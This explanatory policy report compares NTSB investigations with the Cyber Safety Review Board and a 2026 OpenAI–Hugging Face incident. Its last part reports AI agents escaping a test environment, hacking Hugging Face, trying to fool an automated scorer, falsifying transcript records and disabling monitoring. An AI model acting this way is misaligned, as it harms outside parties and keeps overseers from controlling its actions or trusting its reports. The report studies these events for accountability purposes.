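The 2021 recommendation would not have helped flight 5342 even if adopted, because it covered only commuter and on-demand flights such as charters and air tours. The broader requirement that the board had sought since 2008 would have applied to the jet. In a simulation described by the NTSB (2026), ADS-B In alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. Homendy said the helicopter's crew could have had 48 seconds' warning.

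A simulation can show when an alert would have sounded but not what the pilots would have done, although most of a minute is a long time to look for another aircraft or abandon a landing. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position with ADS-B Out. The Army had left the system off for security reasons, and investigators found that it would not have worked anyway, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). An ADS-B receiver can show an aircraft that isn't broadcasting only if a ground station relays its position from radar. Receivers are therefore more dependable if military aircraft broadcast too, and Congress negotiated over both receivers and military broadcasts.

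The Senate's ROTOR Act (Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform) would have made ADS-B In compulsory. The House responded with a competing bill, the ALERT Act (Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency), which covered more of the board's 50 recommendations but was weaker on ADS-B In.

| Proposal | What it would require on ADS-B In |
|---|---|
| NTSB recommendation A-26-31, February 2026 | A display with audible alerts in every aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is compulsory |
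| ROTOR Act, passed by the Senate in December 2025 | ADS-B In for aircraft that must have ADS-B Out |
| ALERT Act as introduced, February 2026 | Equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B, with most non-turbine aircraft covered only around busier airports and some exempt altogether |
| Agreed ROTOR Act, December 2026 | ADS-B In by the end of 2031 for all aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, including military ones, with portable receivers allowed for some |

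The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously. In the House, Sam Graves, who chairs the transportation committee, objected to the burden on general aviation, which includes private flying. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the House's fast-track procedure and fell one vote short in February 2026. The NTSB then told House leaders that it could not support the ALERT Act as written. It objected, among other things, that a committee would negotiate the details and the FAA would have to put the committee's recommendations into the final rule. The board suggested that Congress instead cite the NTSB recommendation by number and order the FAA to carry it out, as Congress had done after the Boeing 737 MAX investigations.

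The House sponsors revised their bill with the NTSB's help. On 25 March, the NTSB accepted in *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had completed the required actions. The House passed the bill by 396 votes to 10 in April, but the two chambers still had to reconcile their versions. In July, the NTSB complained that Congress had left for its summer recess without a final version. Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*) and the military terms in December.

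The agreed bill would also narrow the exception that let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position, so that it no longer covered routine and proficiency flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill when the committee leaders announced the deal on 7 December, and they expected to attach it to a large year-end package. If the bill becomes law, the deadline for fitting ADS-B In will fall almost 24 years after the board first pressed for the equipment.

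The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters in July that the agency could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. In May the agency had promised to "initiate rulemaking to address equipage", but in September the board still could not tell whether the FAA intended to require ADS-B In.

### The 25-hour voice recorder

The board had more success with cockpit voice recorders. Most keep only the last two hours of sound, so the recording of an incident can be overwritten if the plane keeps flying or stays powered up afterward. Investigators lost the cockpit audio this way after an Airbus A320 nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco in July 2017. The plane descended to about 100 feet, above a line of four airliners, before climbing away.

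In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require 25-hour recorders in newly built aircraft (A-18-030) and to have airlines fit them to many existing ones (A-18-031). The FAA issued a final rule on new aircraft in February 2026, more than seven years later. In the meantime, investigators lost the cockpit audio from the Alaska Airlines flight whose door panel blew out in January 2024.

The rule leaves out aircraft already in service, and airliners can fly for decades. The FAA had earlier estimated that a wider requirement might affect about 13,500 aircraft. The board replaced its request for these aircraft with a new one in 2024 (A-24-009), so the original counts as superseded rather than refused.

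European regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, influenced the FAA as well as the board did. They had already adopted similar standards, and manufacturers who sell abroad had reason to fit longer-duration recorders. But the FAA's rule binds every US operator of a new aircraft that must carry a recorder, while US car makers can still decide how much their cars record about automation.

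### When a regulator may be right to refuse

Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues about the constraints that bind a regulator but not the NTSB. The FAA must send a proposed rule to the White House budget office and, if the rule is expensive enough, show that its benefits justify its costs. The journalists found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases when they examined the FAA's correspondence on recommendations with unacceptable ratings.

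Because of this difference, an unacceptable rating does not prove that the regulator was wrong. The board's concerns after the Alaska Airlines accident included children under two, who may travel on a parent's lap. A child is safer in a separate seat, but if parents had to buy one, some families might drive instead. Driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying on an airliner, so the requirement could cause more deaths than it prevented, and an investigator who looks only at aircraft accidents would not see the deaths on the road.

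The FAA's position on ADS-B In is harder to defend. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Homendy said a portable receiver can cost as little as $400. Retrofitting an airliner costs around $50,000, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, and American Airlines had already equipped 298 of its Airbus A321s. At $50,000 each, equipping 13,500 aircraft, the number in the FAA's voice-recorder estimate, would cost $675 million. If this prevented a single collision like the one in Washington, it would cost about $10 million for each life saved. When US agencies assess new rules, they commonly value preventing a death at more than that.

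This calculation is rough. The 13,500 aircraft are not exactly the ones that would need ADS-B In, older models might cost more to convert than an A321, and nobody knows how many collisions the equipment would prevent. Some aircraft already have it, which lowers both the cost and the benefit of a requirement. But the result is close enough to break-even that the FAA should have been required to do a proper calculation before refusing. In the replies quoted by The Air Current, it instead cited the time a rule would take and the adequacy of its existing requirements. The second reason looks very weak after the collision.

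Homendy's answer on cost was that human life is "priceless". That is understandable after a year spent with the victims' families, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between two safety measures when it can't afford both. Congress weighed cost against safety to some extent in the December agreement. Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with visual and audible alerts, while some smaller ones could use portable receivers, which many private pilots already own.

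The FAA's stronger powers made a difference when it used them, as it did on the helicopter route and the voice recorders. It had the power to act on ADS-B In all along but held back, much as NHTSA did with Autopilot until 2021. So weak legal powers at the regulator cannot fully explain the board's trouble with cars. The board also benefited from public pressure on Congress, which could overrule the FAA. The collision had killed 67 people at once, a few miles from the Capitol, and their families kept returning to lobby members. The car crashes never brought the board that kind of support.

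## The Cyber Safety Review Board: an NTSB model tried on software

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which examined major US cyber incidents from 2022 to 2025, had even less power than the NTSB. It had no permanent legal basis, no investigators of its own and no power to issue subpoenas. President Joe Biden created it by executive order in May 2021 and modeled it loosely on the NTSB, according to Federal News Network.

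The order, printed in the Federal Register (2021), placed the CSRB inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its members came from private companies and from government, including the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and DHS's own Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. All the members had full-time jobs elsewhere. The CSRB's charter provided for five full-time CISA employees, but the board was still asking for them after its first review.

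Companies could refuse to give the CSRB information, and nobody had to reply to its recommendations. It also could not choose its own cases. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign one, unless an incident was serious enough to trigger a formal government-wide response.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The CSRB's first review, from February to July 2022, covered Log4j, free software that programs use to record events. A flaw discovered in late 2021 let hackers into systems that used it. More than 80 companies answered the CSRB's requests, but some organisations withheld some or all of the information it wanted. In a review of its own first case, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) called Log4j an "easy" case for getting cooperation, because thousands of organisations shared the problem and few were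 under investigation for it. It expected cooperation to be harder to get for an incident centred on one company.

The CSRB knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks*. But it called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability", meaning it would persist in systems for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board's official summary, *CSRB Review*, lists 19 recommendations. Four of the last five asked someone to explore, examine or study an idea, such as a baseline requirement for software transparency. A recipient could comply with these without making any software safer. CISA noted that Log4j was still a top target for attackers in December 2023. CISA thought this confirmed the CSRB's prediction, but it also suggests that attackers still expected to find unpatched systems.

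The second review covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who extorted companies. The CSRB spoke to targeted companies, researchers and police forces abroad. It found that the group mostly used simple methods, such as tricking employees and stealing phone numbers, according to Intelligence Community News' *CSRB releases report on Lapsus$ activities*. In a SIM swap, a hacker gets a phone company to transfer a victim's number to another phone, and then receives the login codes the victim's employer sends by text. The CSRB urged organisations to stop relying on such codes, and urged phone companies and their regulator to make numbers harder to steal.

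DHS published the report, with ten recommendations, in August 2023. In September, hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM, and CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) presented these attacks as proof that the report was timely. In November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, adopted rules against SIM swaps, and its chairwoman said it was following the CSRB's recommendation. The FCC might have acted without the recommendation, but this is the clearest case of one becoming binding, and it required a regulator with its own powers. Companies that no regulator instructed could ignore the advice.

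### The Microsoft review

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. They reached the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft ran the email service but did not notice the break-in. The State Department discovered it because the department paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alerts for unusual access to mailboxes.

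The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing its consumer keys that year after an outage linked to the manual replacement process. It also had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the software that checked tokens did not properly distinguish consumer keys from business ones. The hackers could therefore use the stolen key to get into essentially any mailbox on the service.

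Microsoft voluntarily gave the CSRB briefings and written answers, and the CSRB's leaders thanked it for its "full cooperation". Nineteen other organisations also contributed, including Microsoft's competitors Amazon, Google and Oracle. These competitors' accounts of how they protected their own keys let the CSRB show that Microsoft lacked safeguards already in use elsewhere.

Microsoft's cooperation had limits. In a blog post of 6 September 2023, it wrote that the hackers most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted this to the CSRB in November but left the post unchanged, and said it believed the errors were "not material". When the CSRB asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally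 privileged information. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the CSRB's report.

The CSRB could not order a correction, but it could keep asking and publish the answers, which appears to have worked. A subpoena probably would not have produced the answer Microsoft withheld, because legal privilege normally protects against subpoenas too.

The CSRB concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key without finding the answer, so the CSRB could explain why the stolen key worked but not how the hackers stole it. The CSRB made 25 recommendations.

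| Number | Recipient | What the CSRB asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft's chief executive and directors | Publish a plan for security reforms, with deadlines, and hold the company's leaders to it |
| 2 | Microsoft's leadership | Consider putting new features behind security improvements |
| 4 | Cloud companies | Stop charging extra for security logs |
| 7 | CISA | Check every year which safeguards the major cloud companies use, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer |
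| 16 | Cloud companies | Promptly correct significant errors in public statements |
| 23 | FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use | Hold special reviews after high-impact incidents and use the results when deciding on approval |

Recommendation 23 had the most potential force, because a company that failed such a review could lose government customers.

Microsoft had begun to change before the CSRB published anything. It announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, and had recently stopped charging extra for detailed logs. In Joyce (2024), *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a member of the CSRB from the NSA credited the company with "significant effort" on its older systems. In January 2024, however, Microsoft disclosed that another group of hackers, whom the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into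 its corporate email. The CSRB took this as a sign that the company still did not give security enough priority.

After the report, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the CSRB had raised. Tesla never gave the NTSB a similar answer, though Microsoft had more reason to give one because it sells services to the agencies whose email the hackers had read. But the CSRB had no equivalent of the NTSB's response classifications, so the public has only Microsoft's account of which recommendations it carried out.

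### The 2023 draft bill

In April 2023, even before the Microsoft review, the CSRB's members voted to send Congress a proposal to establish the board in law. DHS published it as CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. The bill would have given the CSRB permanent staff and let it open a case by a two-thirds vote of its members.

It would also have given the CSRB a limited subpoena power. The chair could issue a subpoena only if a request for voluntary cooperation got an inadequate response and two-thirds of the federal members voting approved. Members from industry could suggest a subpoena but not vote on it. A court could punish a company that defied a subpoena, but the board could not subpoena government agencies, even if an agency had caused the incident. Silvers told The Record that the CSRB would rarely need subpoenas, since the NTSB "almost never uses" its own. The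 NTSB has used them, though, for instance to get phone records after the Williston crash.

The bill would have protected companies that cooperated. Nobody could have sued them for handing over documents, used their submissions as evidence in court or obtained those submissions through a freedom of information request. Regulators could have used the information to write general rules, but not to take action against the company that supplied it. Car companies have no such assurance when they help the NTSB. The protections would not have covered material obtained by subpoena, which would have given companies a reason to cooperate early. Sharing information voluntarily would also not have waived legal privilege, which might have made it easier for Microsoft to answer the question about its blog post.

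The bill would have given the board a power to obtain evidence like the NTSB's, but it did not require anyone, even a government department, to reply to the board's recommendations. By contrast, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days.

Congress did not pass the proposal. Judging by the debate, the main obstacle was giving subpoena power to a body whose members included people from the industry it investigated. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Wheeler (2024), who runs a security company, argued for subpoena power, full-time members and a larger staff. Miller (2024), speaking for a technology trade association, stressed that its members supported voluntary information sharing. The Washington Times (2024) reported that conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate because security experts often move between government and business.

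### Conflicts of interest, choice of cases and independence

The CSRB let people from industry help decide its findings, whereas the NTSB keeps the parties to an investigation out of its analysis. CSRB members had to disclose their finances, and DHS lawyers could exclude them from a case. DHS excluded four members from the Microsoft review. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman who oversaw CISA, therefore overstated the problem when he complained in 2025 of "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

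Adkins of Google was not among the 12 members who took part, so Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft and also briefed the board for the review. DHS lawyers had found no conflict of interest for any of the 12, but they made that assessment internally. The Atlantic Council's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) proposed a public process for handling conflicts, which would have let outsiders judge such decisions.

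The choice of cases also drew criticism. Biden had ordered the CSRB to begin with the hacking campaign discovered in December 2020, in which intruders reached federal agencies through SolarWinds software. The White House and DHS assigned it Log4j instead, which they considered more urgent. They may have been right, but the change left the CSRB without a review of a major breach of the government's own systems. Lawfare called for clear guidelines on which incidents deserved a review. Silvers said the CSRB looked for severe incidents that could yield new lessons and had not already been studied closely. The CSRB argued against fixed thresholds, saying officials needed flexibility.

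The CSRB's members included officials from agencies it might need to criticise, whereas other agencies are not allowed to take part in the NTSB's decisions about cause. One official from CISA and one from the White House budget office, which had set up FedRAMP, took part in the Microsoft review, which made recommendations to both CISA and FedRAMP. Such officials know what their agencies can realistically do but have a reason to be lenient with them. The Atlantic Council thought the CSRB should stay in DHS for the time being and that Congress should consider making it independent later, as it had done with the NTSB.

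### The dismissal of January 2025

In late 2024 the CSRB began its fourth review, into the hacking of nine US telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025).

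The memo did not name the CSRB, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, so its stated reason is not evidence either way on whether the CSRB itself had wasted money. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the removal applied to the non-government members, but the review did not continue with the officials alone. Four Democratic senators later wrote that it "was effectively terminated" that day.

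Trump's nominee for deputy homeland security secretary indicated at his confirmation hearing that the department would eventually restore the CSRB, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that DHS had still not announced any new members by November 2026. In six days that month, failures hit Microsoft's email, the FAA's air traffic system, JPMorgan Chase and an NSA network. Each organisation explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account covering all four. Since September, members of Congress have proposed successors to the CSRB that would also cover AI.

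Rosenzweig (2026) argued in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that such self-serving explanations deserve scepticism even if accurate. Microsoft's uncorrected 2023 blog post supports the point. But the CSRB might not have examined these failures either. None of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage, and an official would have had to assign it the case.

### Enforcement power or a statute

The power to enforce recommendations would have solved few of the CSRB's problems, while the 2023 bill would have solved more, though not all.

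| Problem | Would enforcement power have solved it? | Would the 2023 bill have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations withheld information about Log4j | No | Probably, through subpoenas |
| Recipients could reject or ignore recommendations | Yes | No |
| The CSRB had too few staff | No | Partly, because it required permanent staff but provided no money |
| Officials chose the cases | No | Yes, because members could also open one |
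| DHS could remove members during a review | No | Not clearly |

The last problem ended the CSRB. Even if the board had been able to order Microsoft to replace its signing keys, DHS could still have dismissed its members before they finished investigating Salt Typhoon. The NTSB has never had enforcement power either, yet it finished the Mountain View investigation after Tesla had left the inquiry.

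A statute would have required DHS to maintain a review board, and only Congress could have repealed that requirement. But the bill let the homeland security secretary appoint the members. It gave the outside members two-year terms without limiting the grounds for removing them, so a new secretary might have been able to replace them during a review. The CSRB would also have had to submit its finished report to the secretary, who would have decided how much to publish.

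## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation by consent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several AI models, including one it did not intend to release. Without human direction, models left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The NTSB has a duty to investigate plane crashes, but no US agency had a similar duty to find out why this break-in happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board had been without members for 18 months. OpenAI investigated itself and let a small outside team examine part of what had happened.

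### How the incident became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, according to KQED.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible |
| 6 August | OpenAI gave a technical presentation at Black Hat, a computer security conference |
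| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and the outside team published a separate one |

OpenAI's first statement gave only a basic overview. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail, and John Schulman, a co-founder, asked for a transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). On 24 July, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups urged the Trump administration to open an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

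### Six days at OpenAI

The outside team came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July.

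Congressman Greg Casar later called the investigators "hand-picked". OpenAI did decide whom to admit, but one of them, Greenblatt, had already posted a list of 13 matters for OpenAI to explain. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, after the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. On the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents (copies of a model, each working through a task on its own) that had used the main communication channel. The transcripts included the models' unedited reasoning. The team also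 received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could not run every model involved or search the training data for similar behaviour, though it has argued that a thorough investigation requires both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

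The team still established that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. State attorneys general had written that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, but hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive METR identified.

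METR acknowledged that the agents had falsified some of its evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained records of commands that did not match what the agent had run. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control over the system storing the messages that they could have deleted them fairly easily. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

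The team also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models METR identified in the attack. The model made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident of catching it if it had. METR relied on OpenAI for the data, much as the NTSB had relied on Tesla to extract the car's data after the Williston crash, but it also relied on an OpenAI model for much of the interpretation.

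### What the agreement left out

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a shared internal system that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The dates suit an inquiry into that attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July.

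The two sides also agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

METR could therefore investigate why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. An inquiry into the Tempe crash on the same terms could have explained how Uber's software misclassified Elaine Herzberg, but would have left out the company's poor oversight of its operators.

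OpenAI has supplied some of the missing history in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The admission is damaging, but outsiders have only OpenAI's explanation of how the warning was missed.

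Accounts conflict over how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI says that its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face informed it. METR could not settle the matter because its investigation period ended six days before the alert.

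OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, except where METR noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

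METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried its report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, since it does not need a manufacturer's invitation to investigate a crash.

### Compared with an NTSB investigation

| | METR's inquiry | An NTSB investigation |
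|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | OpenAI saved the data and supplied copies | Investigators can inspect records and test the vehicle themselves |
| Testimony | Researchers answered questions voluntarily | The board can subpoena witnesses |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | The board decides |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact the report | The company comments on facts but does not help write the analysis |
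| Follow-up | OpenAI's fixes were outside the inquiry | The board issues recommendations and publicly rates the replies |

The NTSB's powers do not always produce evidence. Google did not answer the agency's subpoena requests after the San Antonio crash. METR was also faster, publishing four weeks after its agreement with OpenAI, while an NTSB report usually takes one to two years.

OpenAI was free to publish its own account on the same day, and METR did not see it beforehand. Tesla, by contrast, lost its place in the Mountain View investigation after it published its version of events early. The NTSB's rule against early publication keeps a company from shaping public opinion before the investigators finish. But if it had applied to OpenAI, the public would have waited longer to learn about a danger that other AI developers also faced.

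METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the inquiry a strong precedent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" and suggested that, failing that, the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. The third visit is good evidence for METR's view, since OpenAI handed over four times as many transcripts without being obliged to. It also supports the reader's view, because if OpenAI had stopped cooperating after the first visit, METR would have had to base its findings on the sample the company had selected.

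### Demands from the states and Congress

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of material and warning that courts could penalise it for failing to do so (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. OpenAI's account of 26 August describes closer monitoring of such tests but does not say that the company stopped them.

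Alabama, one of the fifteen, later used its legal power to compel answers. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) made 16 requests and ordered OpenAI to respond by 14 September. It covered much of what METR's agreement had excluded, including the safety measures around the test and any other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models. It also barred OpenAI from destroying relevant documents and required a sworn statement that the response was complete. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out that the subpoena relies on a single consumer protection statute.

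Request 8 asks OpenAI to identify everyone working for it who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. These people may be the best witnesses to what the company knew. But employees who expect their names to reach a state prosecutor may hesitate to put future concerns in writing, even though Alabama had joined the demand to protect whistleblowers. The NTSB is kept separate from enforcement to avoid discouraging people in this way.

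Casar and 28 other House members wrote to Altman on 10 August. Their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. As individual members, they could not issue subpoenas. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August, and referred them to its presentation and to reports that it, METR and other companies had written.

Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that OpenAI had not released the logs, said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or disclosed whether it had told any government agency about the incident. He added that it had not addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. He set a new deadline of 15 September. The first letter had apparently obtained little that OpenAI had not already published.

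Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September. He wanted documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its technical report, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He also criticised OpenAI for giving the outside investigators too little information about what led to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Neither Hawley nor Alabama appears to have made public what OpenAI gave them.

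California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and then sued it on 16 November. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He wants a judge to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

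If Bonta wins, a court could order changes that the NTSB could only recommend. But his case also cites OpenAI's own disclosures about its models' misbehaviour. NTSB reports are kept out of damages suits, but OpenAI's disclosures have no similar protection, so the company's lawyers may advise it to publish less next time.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

A California law, SB 53, already required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

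SB 53 sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. They include the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They also include loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face had no reported casualties, so OpenAI's models could break into another company without triggering the law.

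State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed its narrowness on Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A lower threshold would have added little to public knowledge in this case. Developers normally have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after the alert it says led to the discovery. Compulsory reporting would matter more if a developer wanted to hide its role in an attack. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it announced the intrusion.

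### OpenAI's changes and its critics

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It quarantined the main model, paused some training and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It had not been monitoring the models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the attack. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

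These measures address weaknesses that OpenAI admitted. Like Uber, OpenAI began making changes before any official investigator recommended them. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The calculation has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, because each company tested its fix on an event it had already studied.

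The models may also be able to interfere with the monitoring. According to Boone's account of the California lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, responded that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the company's technical and independent reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem.

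OpenAI can fairly claim to have been more open than Tesla, which left the NTSB's recommendations unanswered for years. Casar objects that OpenAI still decides which questions to answer. OpenAI also decides on its own fixes. It consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, on what had happened, but in its August account it names no outside body that will check whether staff pause a run after 30 minutes.

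## Proposed AI incident investigators and what each could compel

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016). Few people in government took up the idea. In June 2023, soon after OpenAI's chief executive testified to Congress about regulating AI, OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) called it surprising that hardly anyone was mentioning review boards.

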